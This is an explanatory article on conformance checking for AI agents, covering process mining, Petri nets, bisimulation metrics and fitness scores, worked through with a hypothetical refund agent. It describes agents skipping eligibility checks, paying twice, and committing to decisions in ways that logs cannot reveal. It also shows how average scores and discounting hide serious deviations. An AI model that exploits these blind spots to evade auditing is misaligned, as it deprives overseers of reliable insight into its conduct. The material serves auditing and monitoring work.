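# Conformance Checking: Measuring How Far an AI System's Behavior Departs from an Intended Reference Model

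## What is compared: observed runs, an inferred model and a reference model

Conformance checking compares what a system did with a description of what its designers intended it to do. The method comes from process mining, which studies how organizations work by analyzing the records their software keeps. If a company requires two approvals for every large purchase, conformance checking finds the recorded purchases that had only one. All conformance checking techniques take the same two inputs, a log of real executions and a model of the intended process (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025, *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*). The output is a list of the places where the two differ, often with a score.

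The same comparison applies to AI agents, which are language models that call software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Developers usually judge an agent by its final answer, which can miss problems in how the agent reached it. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) describe two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In one run, the agent searches the files, reads one and then answers. In the other, it gives the same answer without opening any files. Both runs pass a test of the answer, so developers have to check the steps to see that the agent gathered no evidence in the second run.

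### A refund agent and its log

Consider an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. It should look up the order (L), check whether the order is eligible (C), then either refund the customer (R) or decline (D), and finally notify the customer (N). The shop intends refunds in 60% of cases. R stands for a payment that went through, not for an attempt. Over 100 runs the shop's software recorded this:

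| Trace | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LCRN | 62 | Refund after a check, as intended |
| LCDN | 28 | Refusal after a check, as intended |
| LRN | 8 | Refund without any eligibility check |
| LCRRN | 2 | Refund after a check, paid twice |

A trace is the ordered list of recorded events from one run. An event log is a collection of traces that includes how many times each trace occurs. *A Tour in Process Mining*, by van der Aalst, Carmona and colleagues, uses the example of an order-handling log in which 1,266 orders produced only nine distinct traces. The most common trace occurred 503 times and the rarest occurred twice.

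The refund agent broke the procedure in ten runs. In eight, it paid a refund without checking eligibility, and in two it paid the refund twice. Nothing looked wrong to the eight customers, because an LRN run ends with a payment and a message, just as an LCRN run does. The agent also paid 72 of 100 customers when the shop intended about 60, a fault that can't be seen in any single run. The missing checks may explain much of this excess. If the agent had declined all eight unchecked orders, the log would hold 64 refunds and 36 refusals, which is close to the intended split. The log doesn't show whether those orders were eligible, because the agent never checked.

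### From raw records to event labels

Real agents produce long messages, tool calls with arguments, error reports and sometimes written reasoning. In process mining, an event is a record with at least a case identifier, an activity and a timestamp, and a trace consists of all the events with the same case identifier. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) applies this definition to a language model's mathematical reasoning, treating each question as a case and each step, such as formulating a strategy, as an activity.

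The abstraction function maps raw messages and tool calls to a finite set of event labels, each standing for an activity. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, assign labels in a fixed order of priority. If a message contains a tool call, the tool's name becomes the label. Otherwise, the function looks for an action tag, then for a command in a code block, and if it finds neither, it combines the sender's role with the content type. Across twelve public datasets, this gave between 6 and 42 labels. A coarser function that kept only the role left some datasets with three labels or fewer, too few to tell most procedures apart.

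The choice determines what a check can find. A function that keeps only tool names gives a refund of $20 and a refund of $2,000 the same label. If R stood for every call to the payment tool, a harmless second attempt after a network failure would look like a double payment. Combining logs from several systems makes this problem worse. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that converting records to a common format does not give them equivalent meanings, because each source has its own mapping rules.

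According to Wang and colleagues, most logging tools record inputs, outputs and timing, while fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. The shop can see that no check took place in the eight LRN runs, but without permission records it cannot tell whether a supervisor had waived the check.

The analyst must also decide how to handle events that the reference model does not mention. In *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, Rozinat and van der Aalst remove them before the analysis, reasoning that a log is often more detailed than the model. This is reasonable for status messages but risky for an AI agent, because a call to a tool outside the procedure, such as one that deletes customer records, would be removed before the comparison. Their paper also offers a partial safeguard, a coverage figure that gives the share of logged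 events whose label occurs in the model.

### The policy behind the log

The log is evidence about the agent's policy. A policy here is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which an AI system chooses its next action or token (a word or piece of a word) given what came before. The shop's refund policy is a separate thing and is part of the intended behavior.

A log is only a sample from the policy. Van der Aalst and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true system outside a simulation, and that a log contains no examples of what could not happen. Longer observation tends to reveal new behavior. Even for the small refund agent, a fault that occurs in 1% of runs has roughly a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 independent runs.

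### Finite automata and Petri nets

A reference model prescribes the intended behavior, and the analyst compares what happened against it. Rozinat and van der Aalst contrast prescriptive models with descriptive ones, which are meant only to capture how people already work and leave them free to deviate, as hospital staff must in an emergency.

The finite automaton is one of the simplest formal notations. It consists of a finite set of states joined by labeled arrows, and each event moves the system along one arrow. The refund procedure needs five states, numbered 0 to 4. L leads from 0 to 1 and C from 1 to 2. Both R and D lead from 2 to 3, and N leads from 3 to 4, where a run may end. The automaton accepts exactly two traces, LCRN and LCDN. LRN fails at its second event because state 1 has no arrow labeled R. LCRRN fails at its fourth event because the first refund leaves the system in state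 3, where the only outgoing arrow is labeled N.

A Petri net describes the same procedure with places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as boxes. Places hold tokens (markers, unrelated to a language model's tokens), and the state of the process is how many tokens each place holds. A transition can fire when every place leading into it holds a token. Firing takes one token from each of those places and puts one into each place the transition leads to. For the refund agent, a single token starts in the first place. L moves it to the second place and C moves it to the third, where either R or D can fire. Either one moves the token to the fourth place, and N moves it to the last. In an LRN run, the token is still in the second place when R occurs, so the transition for R cannot fire.

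With a single token, the Petri net and the automaton are two drawings of the same model. Their structures differ when steps can happen in any order. Suppose the shop adds a fraud screen that may run before or after the eligibility check. In the Petri net, L now produces two tokens, one for each task, and R and D wait until both tasks have finished. The automaton instead needs separate states for neither task done, only the first, only the second, and both. Rozinat and van der Aalst calculate that eight such tasks can occur in 40,320 different orders. An automaton needs 256 states to track which tasks are complete, while a Petri net needs only eight transitions and sixteen places. Petri nets therefore have a practical advantage for modeling agents that call several tools at once.

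Available software also limits the choice of notation. *M2-PALE* (2026) describes process models that three algorithms built from the logs of two game-playing agents. The process-mining toolkit ProM could replay the logs on Petri nets, but it had no conformance analysis for the other type of net, which one algorithm produced.

### Other forms of reference

A Markov chain can include the 60% figure, which neither drawing contains. It is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The automaton above becomes a Markov chain if the arrow for R has probability 0.6, the arrow for D has 0.4, and every other arrow has 1. LCRN then has probability 0.6, LCDN has 0.4, and every other trace has zero. Against this reference, the 72 refunds are a discrepancy on their own.

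Temporal rules list conditions instead of permitted paths. For the shop, natural rules would be that a check comes before any refund, no run contains more than one refund, and a notification eventually follows every lookup. Temporal logic writes the last one as G(L → F N), where G means "at every point" and F means "at some later point". Elkoussy and Perez use a language of this kind for tool-using agents, derived from first-order linear temporal logic, in which a rule can also refer to particular values such as file names. Their direct motivation was DECLARE, an older rule language for business processes. *Aligning Event Logs and Declarative Process Models for Conformance Checking*, by de Leoni, Maggi and van der Aalst, had already adapted log comparison to such rule-based models. Rules differ in when a violation becomes certain. A refund without a check is a violation as soon as it happens,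 so software can block it, but a missing notification is certain only when the run is over.

Rules allow whatever they do not mention. The trace LN, in which the agent looks up the order and writes to the customer without deciding anything, satisfies all three rules, though the automaton rejects it. *Tool-Assisted Conformance Checking to Reference Process Models* (Rumpe, Stachon and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as a choice between a closed-world and an open-world reading. On a closed-world reading, any step that is not in the reference model is a deviation. An open-world reading allows extra steps as long as the listed steps occur in the required order. Two analysts with the same diagram can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same run unless they first agree on a reading.

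Many references exist only as text, such as a regulation, a staff handbook or the principles an AI company publishes for its models. Rehse and colleagues treat any process model as a set of rules, which such a document may impose. To apply the text, someone must either translate it into a formal notation or judge each run by reading, and both can introduce errors. For example, "Refund only eligible customers" does not specify which recorded event establishes eligibility. To avoid such errors, Elkoussy and Perez write their rules directly in terms of the tools and their arguments instead of translating them automatically from English.

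A reference can also be another copy of the same AI system. Suppose a company rents access to a language model whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its policy, are also available from a source the auditor trusts. The auditor can give the same prompts to the rented service and the trusted copy and compare the outputs. Nobody has to write down what good behavior is, but the comparison only shows whether the service matches the trusted copy, and any fault in that copy becomes part of the standard.

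### Scoring the log or comparing two models

Van der Aalst's *Business Alignment* distinguishes two ways to compare a log with a reference model. In "conformance testing", the analyst compares each trace directly with the reference model. In "Delta analysis", the analyst first infers a model that summarizes the observed traces (an automaton, Petri net or Markov chain) and then compares it with the reference model.

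His order-handling example illustrates both routes. In one recorded case, a customer pays right after the order is registered. Replaying this case on the prescribed Petri net fails at the payment, because the net requires the bill to be sent first. The model built from the log generalizes such failures by allowing the bill to be sent before or after the payment is received. It also shows that the shop never sends a second bill, although the prescribed process provides for reminders.

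For the refund agent, a crude inferred model has one state per activity and an arrow for every pair of events that occurred in succession. Compared with the procedure, it has two extra arrows, from L to R and from R back to R, which summarize ten faulty runs. But because the arrow from R to itself is a loop, the model also permits three refunds in a row, or a double refund without a check, and the log contains neither. The agent might do these things given enough time, or they may be artifacts of how the model summarizes the log.

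The summary can also lose information. Cho and colleagues build their automata in much this way and then delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only continuation from its state. This filter would keep the refund agent's double payment because it happened twice. If it had happened only once, the filter would remove it from the inferred model, but a direct check of the log would still find it.

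Van der Aalst listed two drawbacks of comparing models. There may be too few events to infer a reliable model, and the comparison yields no number for the degree of fit. The first drawback remains, but the second has weakened because bisimulation metrics now measure the distance between two probabilistic models. Unlike a log, a comparison of models also covers runs that have not happened yet. Rumpe and colleagues ask whether every execution that a concrete model permits respects the reference model. In their example, one wrong junction in a workflow lets work proceed when a single parallel branch has finished instead of all of them. A designer can find that mistake before anyone uses the workflow.

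### Forbidden behavior and missing behavior

A log and a reference model can differ in two ways. García-Bañuelos, van Beest and colleagues, in *Complete and Interpretable Conformance Checking of Business Processes*, call behavior that was observed but not allowed "unfitting log behavior", and behavior that is allowed but never observed "additional model behavior". In their example, a bank must check both the credit history and the income of every loan applicant, and it may ask for further information and assess the application again. Some recorded cases lack the income check, which is unfitting log behavior, and no case contains the second assessment, which is additional model behavior. Process mining has a family of fitness scores for the first kind of difference and a family of precision scores for the second.

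The two findings need different amounts of evidence. If the log is accurate, one LRN run is enough to establish that the refund agent can pay without checking. The absence of a permitted run is much harder to interpret. Rozinat and van der Aalst give an insurance process in which one permitted order of steps is missing from all their example logs, probably only because it would require two slow expert checks to finish before a quick routine one.

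The refund log has no gap of this kind, since both intended traces occur in it. But suppose a log contained 100 runs that all read LCRN. Every run would conform, and comparison with the automaton would show only an unused arrow, even though an agent that checks eligibility and then always pays is not doing its job. The Markov chain would reveal the problem, because if the agent declined 40% of requests as intended, the probability of seeing no refusal in 100 independent runs would be below one in 10²².

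## Proofs about trace equivalence and bisimulation

An auditor who has models of both the agent and the intended behavior can use a proof to determine whether the two match. But "match" has several definitions, and two agents can be identical under one and very different under another.

### Definitions of sameness

Trace inclusion holds if every trace of the agent is also a trace of the reference model. The refund agent fails this test because it produces the traces LRN and LCRRN, which the procedure does not allow. Trace equivalence requires inclusion in both directions. An agent that checks every order and then always pays satisfies inclusion, but it is not trace equivalent to the procedure, which also allows refusals.

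Bisimulation also compares the choices available during a run. A bisimulation is a relation that pairs states of one system with states of the other. If two states are paired and one system can take a step, the other must be able to take a step with the same label, and the states they reach must also be paired. Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their starting states.

*The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) orders eleven definitions of equivalence by how finely they distinguish systems, from trace equivalence, the coarsest, to bisimulation, the finest. "Linear time" refers to definitions that consider only sequences of events, and "branching time" to those that also consider when a system makes its choices. A longer version, *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I* (2001), has fifteen definitions.

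Most of these definitions correspond to an observer with particular powers. For trace equivalence, the observer can only read the names of actions off a display. For failure equivalence, a finer definition, the observer can also block some actions and see whether the system stalls. For simulation equivalence, the observer can copy the system in the middle of a run and watch the copies separately. Bisimulation requires an observer who can copy the system and also be sure of seeing every way it might respond. Van Glabbeek reports the objection that this last power is unrealistic, and argues that the right definition depends on where the system will run and what its user cares about.

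Van Glabbeek counts unfinished runs as traces, so LC is a trace of the refund procedure. Trace equivalence therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that always finishes from one that sometimes stops after the check and never answers the customer. Completed trace equivalence, one level finer on the spectrum, does distinguish them because it also compares the runs after which nothing more can happen. An auditor can use this stricter comparison if the log marks where each run ended.

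### Two agents with the same traces

Suppose agent P looks up the order, checks eligibility and then decides, refunding with probability 0.6 and declining with probability 0.4. Agent Q decides with the same probabilities before the check and carries out its decision afterwards. Both agents produce LCRN with probability 0.6 and LCDN with probability 0.4, so no one can use a log of these events, however long, to tell them apart.

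After the check, P is in one state from which it can still refund or decline, while Q is in one of two states, each with its outcome already fixed. If we ignore the probabilities, P and Q are equivalent under trace and completed trace equivalence but not under van Glabbeek's other nine definitions. An observer could expose the difference by blocking the payment tool after the check. P could still decline, but Q would stall whenever it had committed to a refund. This test is less reliable on a language model, which may switch to declining after receiving the error message.

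An auditor can ignore the difference if they only want to know how often customers get refunds or whether a check precedes every payment. The difference matters if the check is supposed to inform the decision, because Q runs the check without using the result. It also matters if a supervisor reviews cases after the check, because Q's decision is already fixed by then.

An auditor could tell Q from P by restarting the agent many times from a copy of its state saved after the check. Copies of P would split about 60 to 40, while all copies of Q from the same run would make the same choice. The saved state must include whatever holds Q's decision, such as hidden reasoning text. If the auditor saves only the visible messages, Q may decide again after each restart and look just like P.

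Better event labels are often a simpler solution. Suppose 60% of orders are eligible and the log records the result of each eligibility check. If P refunds exactly the eligible orders and Q refunds 60% of orders independently of the result, then 48% of Q's runs contradict the check: 24% refund an ineligible order and 24% refuse an eligible one. None of P's runs do, so an ordinary comparison of traces reveals the fault.

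### Trace distance

Two probabilistic systems are trace equivalent when every trace has the same probability in both. The trace distance measures how far they are from equivalence as the total variation distance between their trace distributions, which is the largest difference between the two systems' probabilities for any set of traces. Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, explains that this distance also equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all individual traces.

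The refund log gives a small example. Treat its frequencies as the agent's true probabilities and compare them with the Markov chain that refunds 60% of orders:

| Trace | Agent | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCRN | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| LCDN | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| LRN | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| LCRRN | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The differences add up to 0.24, so the trace distance is 0.12. The set of traces with the largest gap contains only LCDN, the refusals.

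Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, interpret the trace distance d between two systems in terms of how well an observer can tell them apart. If a fair coin toss selects one of the systems and an observer sees a single trace from it, the best possible observer names the right system with probability ½ + ½d. For the refund agent and its reference, this probability is 56%.

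Trace distance does not account for harm. An agent that checked every order but refunded 72% of them would also be at distance 0.12 from the reference, despite breaking none of the procedure's rules.

### The bisimulation metric

Two states of a Markov chain are probabilistically bisimilar if they have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. The slightest change in a probability can make two bisimilar states fail this yes-or-no test, so researchers replaced it with a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. According to *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024), Desharnais and colleagues introduced such metrics in 1999, and van Breugel and Worrell put them into fixed-point form in 2001.

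Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2018), in *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains*, define the distance δ between states s and t as follows:

- δ(s, t) = 1 if s and t have different labels
- δ(s, t) = λ · K(τ(s), τ(t)) if they have the same label

Here τ(s) is the probability distribution over the states that can follow s, and λ is a discount factor, greater than 0 and at most 1. K is the Kantorovich distance, which is the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other:

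K(μ, ν) = the minimum over ω of Σ ω(u, v) · δ(u, v)

Bacci and colleagues compare this to filling a hole with a pile of sand. The distribution μ describes the pile, ν describes the hole, and ω(u, v) is the amount of sand moved from u to v. Each move is weighted by the distance between u and v. A valid plan ω, called a coupling, uses up the whole pile and fills the whole hole.

Since δ appears on both sides of the definition, the distance is a fixed point, meaning a set of values that the rule leaves unchanged. If there are several fixed points, the smallest is the right one. One way to find it is to set every distance to zero and apply the rule repeatedly, which makes the values rise toward it.

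For P and Q it is easier to work backward from the end. Label each state with the event recorded on entering it. A refund state and a decline state are at distance 1. Now compare P just after the check with Q just after the check:

| P's state | Q's state | Distance, λ = 1 | Distance, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, undecided | Checked, will refund | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Checked, undecided | Checked, will decline | 0.6 | 0.54 |
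| Looked up | Looked up | 0.48 | 0.389 |

In the top row, Q always refunds while P declines with probability 0.4, so the plan must move 0.4 of the probability from decline to refund, at a cost of 1 per unit. In the second row, Q always declines while P refunds with probability 0.6, so the plan must move 0.6 from refund to decline at the same unit cost. After the lookup, Q enters its "will refund" state with probability 0.6 and its "will decline" state with probability 0.4. The undiscounted distance between the agents is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, although their trace distance is zero.

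The gap arises because the two distances match the agents at different times. Trace distance compares complete runs, so each of P's refunds can be matched with one of Q's. The bisimulation metric has to match the agents step by step. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also estimates the metric from samples, describes this as a rule that neither process can look into the other's future. After the check, Q's outcome is fixed and P's is not, so no matching can ensure that they end the same way.

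### What a small distance guarantees

The undiscounted metric δ is an upper bound on the trace distance. We can prove this by running two Markov chains side by side, choosing the coupling at each step to minimize the probability that their labels ever disagree. This minimum probability is δ. The chains produce the same trace as long as their labels agree, so the probability of any set of traces differs between them by at most δ.

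Discounting weakens this guarantee. Bacci and colleagues prove a similar bound for any λ, but it applies to altered chains that stop with probability 1 − λ at every step. Suppose two agents behave identically for 49 steps and then always act differently at step 50. Their trace distance is 1, but with λ = 0.9 their bisimulation distance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A discount is therefore a poor choice for agents whose most serious actions, such as payments or deletions, come late in a run.

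A related metric bounds differences in value. It applies to Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains with actions to choose from and a reward for each action. The value of a state is the total reward the system can expect from there on, with each later reward reduced by a discount factor γ. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state s in one process and a state s′ in another as

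d(s, s′) = the maximum over actions a of |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ · K(P₁(s, a), P₂(s′, a))

where R is the reward, P is the distribution over next states, and K now uses d as its cost. They prove that the best achievable values in s and s′ differ by at most d(s, s′). The proof goes by induction on the number of steps ahead. For any action, the difference in value is at most the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted difference in expected future value. By the induction hypothesis, the future values of two matched states differ by at most the distance between them, so the transport cost covers the second part.

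Tao and colleagues also bound the metric for two processes with the same states, and their bound allows large errors in value even when the errors in the model are small. Suppose two models agree on all rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and their distributions over next states never differ by more than 0.01 in total variation. With γ = 0.95, values can range from 0 to 20, and the bound allows the two models' values to differ by up to 3.8.

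All these bounds guarantee that two systems have similar outcomes when the distance between them is small, but a large distance does not prove that their outcomes differ. For example, if each refund costs the shop $50, P and Q both cost it $30 per request on average. A metric based on cost would still put them $24 apart, because step-by-step matching pairs a refund with a refusal 48% of the time.

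### Errors that accumulate over a run

ε-bisimulation relaxes bisimulation by allowing a small error at each step. Bian and Abate define it as a symmetric relation between states with the same label. If s and t form a pair, then for any set of states that s can enter with probability p, the probability that t enters a state paired with some member of that set must be at least p − ε. With finitely many states, setting ε to zero gives exact bisimulation.

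Their main theorem states that if two states are ε-bisimilar, the trace distance after k steps is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is about 0.39. A step here is a move from one state to the next.

Bian and Abate also show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, one system stays in its starting state forever, while the other leaves it with probability ε at every step and enters a state with a new label. The probability that the second system has left after k steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a forbidden tool call at each step, then ε = 0.01, and about 39% of its 50-step runs contain a violation. To keep the bound at 0.05 over 50 steps, ε would have to be about 0.001.

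For a particular pair of systems, the bound can be far larger than the true trace distance. For example, P and Q are ε-bisimilar only if ε is at least 0.4, so two steps after the lookup, when the decision becomes visible, the bound is 0.64. The true trace distance is zero.

The definition also matters, because other papers use "approximate bisimulation" for weaker conditions. One common version compares probabilities only for closed sets, which contain every state paired with any of their members. Bian and Abate construct a row of states in which each differs from its neighbor by at most ε, but the two ends behave in opposite ways. Because each state is paired with its neighbor, the whole row forms a single closed set, and where in the row a system lands makes no difference under the weaker definition. Two states that satisfy this definition can differ by 1 in their probability of reaching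 a given outcome within two steps. An auditor who relies on the k-step bound should check that the software uses the stronger definition.

### Agents that never stop

When runs never end, an arbitrarily small error in one probability can move the undiscounted distance from its minimum, 0, to its maximum, 1. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) compares a fair coin with a coin that has a slight bias ε. If each coin is tossed until it lands on tails, the distance is ε/(0.5 + ε), or about 0.02 for a bias of 0.01. If the tossing goes on forever, any nonzero bias raises the distance from 0 to 1, because the share of tails over infinitely many tosses reveals the bias with certainty.

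This is a serious problem for models built from data, whose probabilities are always approximate. Distances that start above zero can jump too. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, by Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which the distance between two states jumps from 0.05 to 1. The paper proves that a distance δ cannot jump if and only if the two chains can be run side by side so that, with probability 1 − δ, they meet in the very same state. It also gives an efficient test for this condition, which added little to the time needed to compute the distance in the paper's experiments.

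For agents that carry out one task and stop, such as the refund agent, the problem disappears if the two models share a single final state with its own label. Two side-by-side runs whose labels never disagree must then enter that state at the same moment, so the condition always holds. For an agent that runs indefinitely, such as one that monitors a server, a distance over a fixed number of steps is more informative.

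### Which distances a computer can calculate

When both models are known and finite, some of these quantities are easy to compute and others are very hard. Apart from the papers above, the main results come from *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) and *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024). In the table, "polynomial time" means that computation time grows no faster than a fixed power of the models' size.

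| Question | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Are the trace distributions identical? | Polynomial time | Kiefer |
| Is the trace distance exactly 1? | Polynomial time | Chen and Kiefer |
| Is the trace distance above a given threshold? | Undecidable | Kiefer |
| What is the trace distance, to a chosen precision? | #P-hard | Kiefer |
| What is the bisimulation distance? | Polynomial time | Fatmi and colleagues |
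| Are two states ε-bisimilar? | Polynomial time, about n⁷ for n states | Bian and Abate |
| Can changes of at most ε make the models bisimilar? | NP-complete | Spork and colleagues |

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Kiefer's proof starts from the problem of whether a given probabilistic automaton accepts some input with probability above one half, which is known to be undecidable. It converts any probabilistic automaton into a pair of Markov chains and a threshold, so that the trace distance between the chains exceeds the threshold exactly when the automaton accepts some input with probability above one half. An algorithm that could decide whether the trace distance exceeds a given threshold would therefore also solve the automaton problem, which is impossible.

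This matters less in practice than it may seem, because an algorithm can approximate the trace distance as closely as desired and so will eventually settle any case in which the distance is not exactly equal to the threshold. The greater obstacle is the time the approximation takes. Kiefer shows that it is #P-hard even for models without loops, such as the refund procedure. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, and no known method solves them in polynomial time. A five-state model is easy to handle because a computer can list its traces, but the number of traces can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

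The bisimulation distance offers a way around this because it can be computed efficiently and is an upper bound on the trace distance. If it is below the auditor's tolerance, so is the trace distance. If it is above, as the 0.48 for P and Q might be, the trace distance could still be above or below the tolerance. Fatmi and colleagues use policy iteration, which is faster in practice than the linear programming algorithm, though linear programming has the better theoretical guarantee. Memory limited the size of the models they could test on a laptop with 16 gigabytes.

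The n⁷ figure for ε-bisimulation limits its use to small models. With 42 states, one for each label in the largest set Cho and colleagues obtained from agent traces, n⁷ is about 2 × 10¹¹, which is manageable, but with 1,000 states it is 10²¹.

Shrinking a large model first is itself a hard problem. Bacci and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any model with a given number of states lies within a given bisimulation distance of the original. Merging the most similar states, a natural shortcut, can miss the closest model of a given size. In one of their examples, merging gives a five-state model at distance 1/4 at best, while another five-state model lies at 1/6.

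### From a model to a real agent

Bian and Abate test their bound on an invented weather model in which the chance of rain depends on the humidity. Humidity can take infinitely many values, so they divide it into 1,000 intervals and prove that the simplified model is 0.001-bisimilar to the original. The simplified model gives a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact probability is 0.3658, so the actual error is 0.0004. The proof relies on knowing the formula that governs the weather in the model.

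Nobody has such a formula for an agent built on a language model. The agent's next action can depend on all the text it has received, while a model with a few dozen states represents many different situations with the same state. Suppose the inferred model shows a 1% chance of a refund without a check. That figure may be an average over customers, and the agent may skip the check every time a customer claims to be a manager. A bound based on ε = 0.01 would then be wrong for those customers, because ε-bisimulation requires the error to be small in every state, not just on average.

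By the triangle inequality, the trace distance between the real agent and the reference is at most the distance between the agent and its inferred model plus the distance between the inferred model and the reference. A proof can bound the second distance, but bounding the first requires evidence from the agent itself, which may become outdated when the developer updates the language model or users change their requests.

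Proofs are most useful for the ordinary software around the agent. Suppose every payment must pass through a program that rejects it unless the log already contains an eligibility check and no earlier refund for the same order. Because this program has only a few states and its code is available, an auditor can prove that LRN and LCRRN will never occur, whatever the language model does. The proof assumes that the program works as written and that there is no other way to pay. It would not show that the agent refunds the right customers.

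## Process-mining measures and their known properties

A proof requires a complete model of each system, but an auditor often has only a log and a written procedure. Process mining offers several scores for comparing the two. On the refund log, where ten of 100 runs broke the procedure, the main scores range from 0.88 to 0.99. They differ in what they count as an error and what they divide the errors by.

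The simplest fitness score is the share of runs that the model can reproduce, which is 0.90 here. Counting each distinct trace once gives 0.50, because the model can reproduce two of the four traces. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (Syring, Tax and van der Aalst, 2019) uses both scores as baselines. Neither gives partial credit, so a run with one missing step counts the same as a run of random tool calls. Token replay and alignments give partial credit by counting errors within each run.

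### Token-based replay

Token replay runs each trace through the Petri net and forces every recorded event to happen. If an event's transition cannot fire because a place is empty, the software adds the missing token and continues. Here is the replay of LRN, the run that paid without a check:

| Step | Tokens consumed | Tokens produced | Tokens missing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | A token appears in the first place |
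| L | 1 | 1 | 0 | The token moves to the second place |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | The third place is empty, so the software adds a token there and fires R |
| N | 1 | 1 | 0 | The token produced by R moves to the last place |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | The software removes the token from the last place |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 1 | One token remains in the second place |

The token left in the second place marks the skipped check. With c tokens consumed, p produced, m missing and r remaining, the score is

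fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

For LRN this is ½(1 − 1/4) + ½(1 − 1/4) = 0.75. The double payment, LCRRN, also has one missing and one remaining token, but it consumes six tokens and produces six, so it scores 5/6, or about 0.83. For the whole log, the software adds up the counts before applying the formula. The 100 runs consume 494 tokens and produce 494, with ten missing and ten remaining, so the log's fitness is 0.980.

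Token replay is fast, but its score depends on how someone drew the model. For example, adding a redundant second copy of the place between the check and the decision doesn't change which traces the procedure allows, but LRN then has two missing tokens and its score drops from 0.75 to 0.675. Silent transitions, which are steps that leave no event in the log, can also affect the score. Syring and colleagues explain that a trace may then have several routes through the net with different token counts, so the score can depend on which route the software takes.

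Leftover tokens can also hide later errors. If the agent pays twice and then notifies the customer twice, the extra token from the second payment lets the second notification fire normally. This run, LCRRNN, scores 6/7, higher than the 5/6 for the double payment alone, although it contains one more mistake.

### Alignments

An alignment matches the observed trace to a complete trace that the model allows. The closest match for LRN is LCRN:

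| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | L | – | R | N |
| Model | L | C | R | N |

The matching pairs are synchronous moves and normally have zero cost. The gap above C is a model move, a step that the model requires but the log does not contain. A log move is a recorded event with no counterpart in the model, such as the second R in LCRRN in the refund log. *RapidProM* (2017), a paper on process-mining software, gives the example of an office sending a traffic fine for credit collection when the process model does not include that activity.

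The software finds the alignment with the fewest mismatches by searching for a shortest path. Each point on the path combines a position in the trace with a state of the model. From any point, the software can advance in both the trace and the model if their labels match, or advance in only one, which adds 1 to the path's length. LRN has four positions and the refund automaton has five states, so there are only 20 points to search. Models with many parallel tasks have far more states, which can make alignments slow to compute.

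The fitness score divides the cost by the worst case, in which nothing matches. The software would then have to delete every recorded event and insert the model's cheapest complete trace:

fitness = 1 − cost / (number of recorded events + number of runs × length of the model's shortest trace)

LRN has a cost of 1 out of a possible 3 + 4 = 7, so its fitness is 6/7, or about 0.857. LCRRN has a cost of 1 out of a possible 5 + 4 = 9, so its fitness is 8/9, or about 0.889. The whole log contains 394 events, so its worst-case cost is 394 + 100 × 4 = 794. Its actual cost is 10, so its fitness is 1 − 10/794, or about 0.987.

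Alignments can also handle uncertain records. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst, 2020) gives upper and lower bounds on conformance when it is unclear whether an event took place or what its label should be. This is useful if another AI model assigns the labels. Suppose the eight LRN runs each contained a message that might have been an eligibility check. The log's fitness would be 0.987 if none of the messages were checks and 0.998 if all of them were.

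### Why the average hides the missing checks

The agent skipped the check in eight of the 72 runs that paid a refund (11%), but its fitness was still 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. Fitness is this high because the eight errors are averaged over every event in every run, including lookups, notifications and refusals that were never likely to go wrong.

Even an agent that never checked before paying would score well. If all 72 refunds were LRN and the other 28 runs were correct refusals, the alignment cost would be 72 out of a possible 728, and fitness would be 0.90. A single error lowers fitness even less in a longer procedure. If the agent skips only the safety check in a 50-step procedure, the run scores 1 − 1/99, or 0.99.

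An auditor can give serious deviations a higher cost. If a missing check costs 10 and every other deviation costs 1, the fitness of LRN falls from 0.857 to 0.375, but the fitness of the log falls only to 0.952. The log's fitness changes little because the model's shortest trace includes a check, so the higher weight also raises the worst-case cost in the denominator, from 794 to 1,694. However large the weight, the log's fitness never falls below 0.92, the share of runs that contain a check. The cost per run, which is not divided by the worst case, shows the change more clearly, rising from 0.10 to 0.82.

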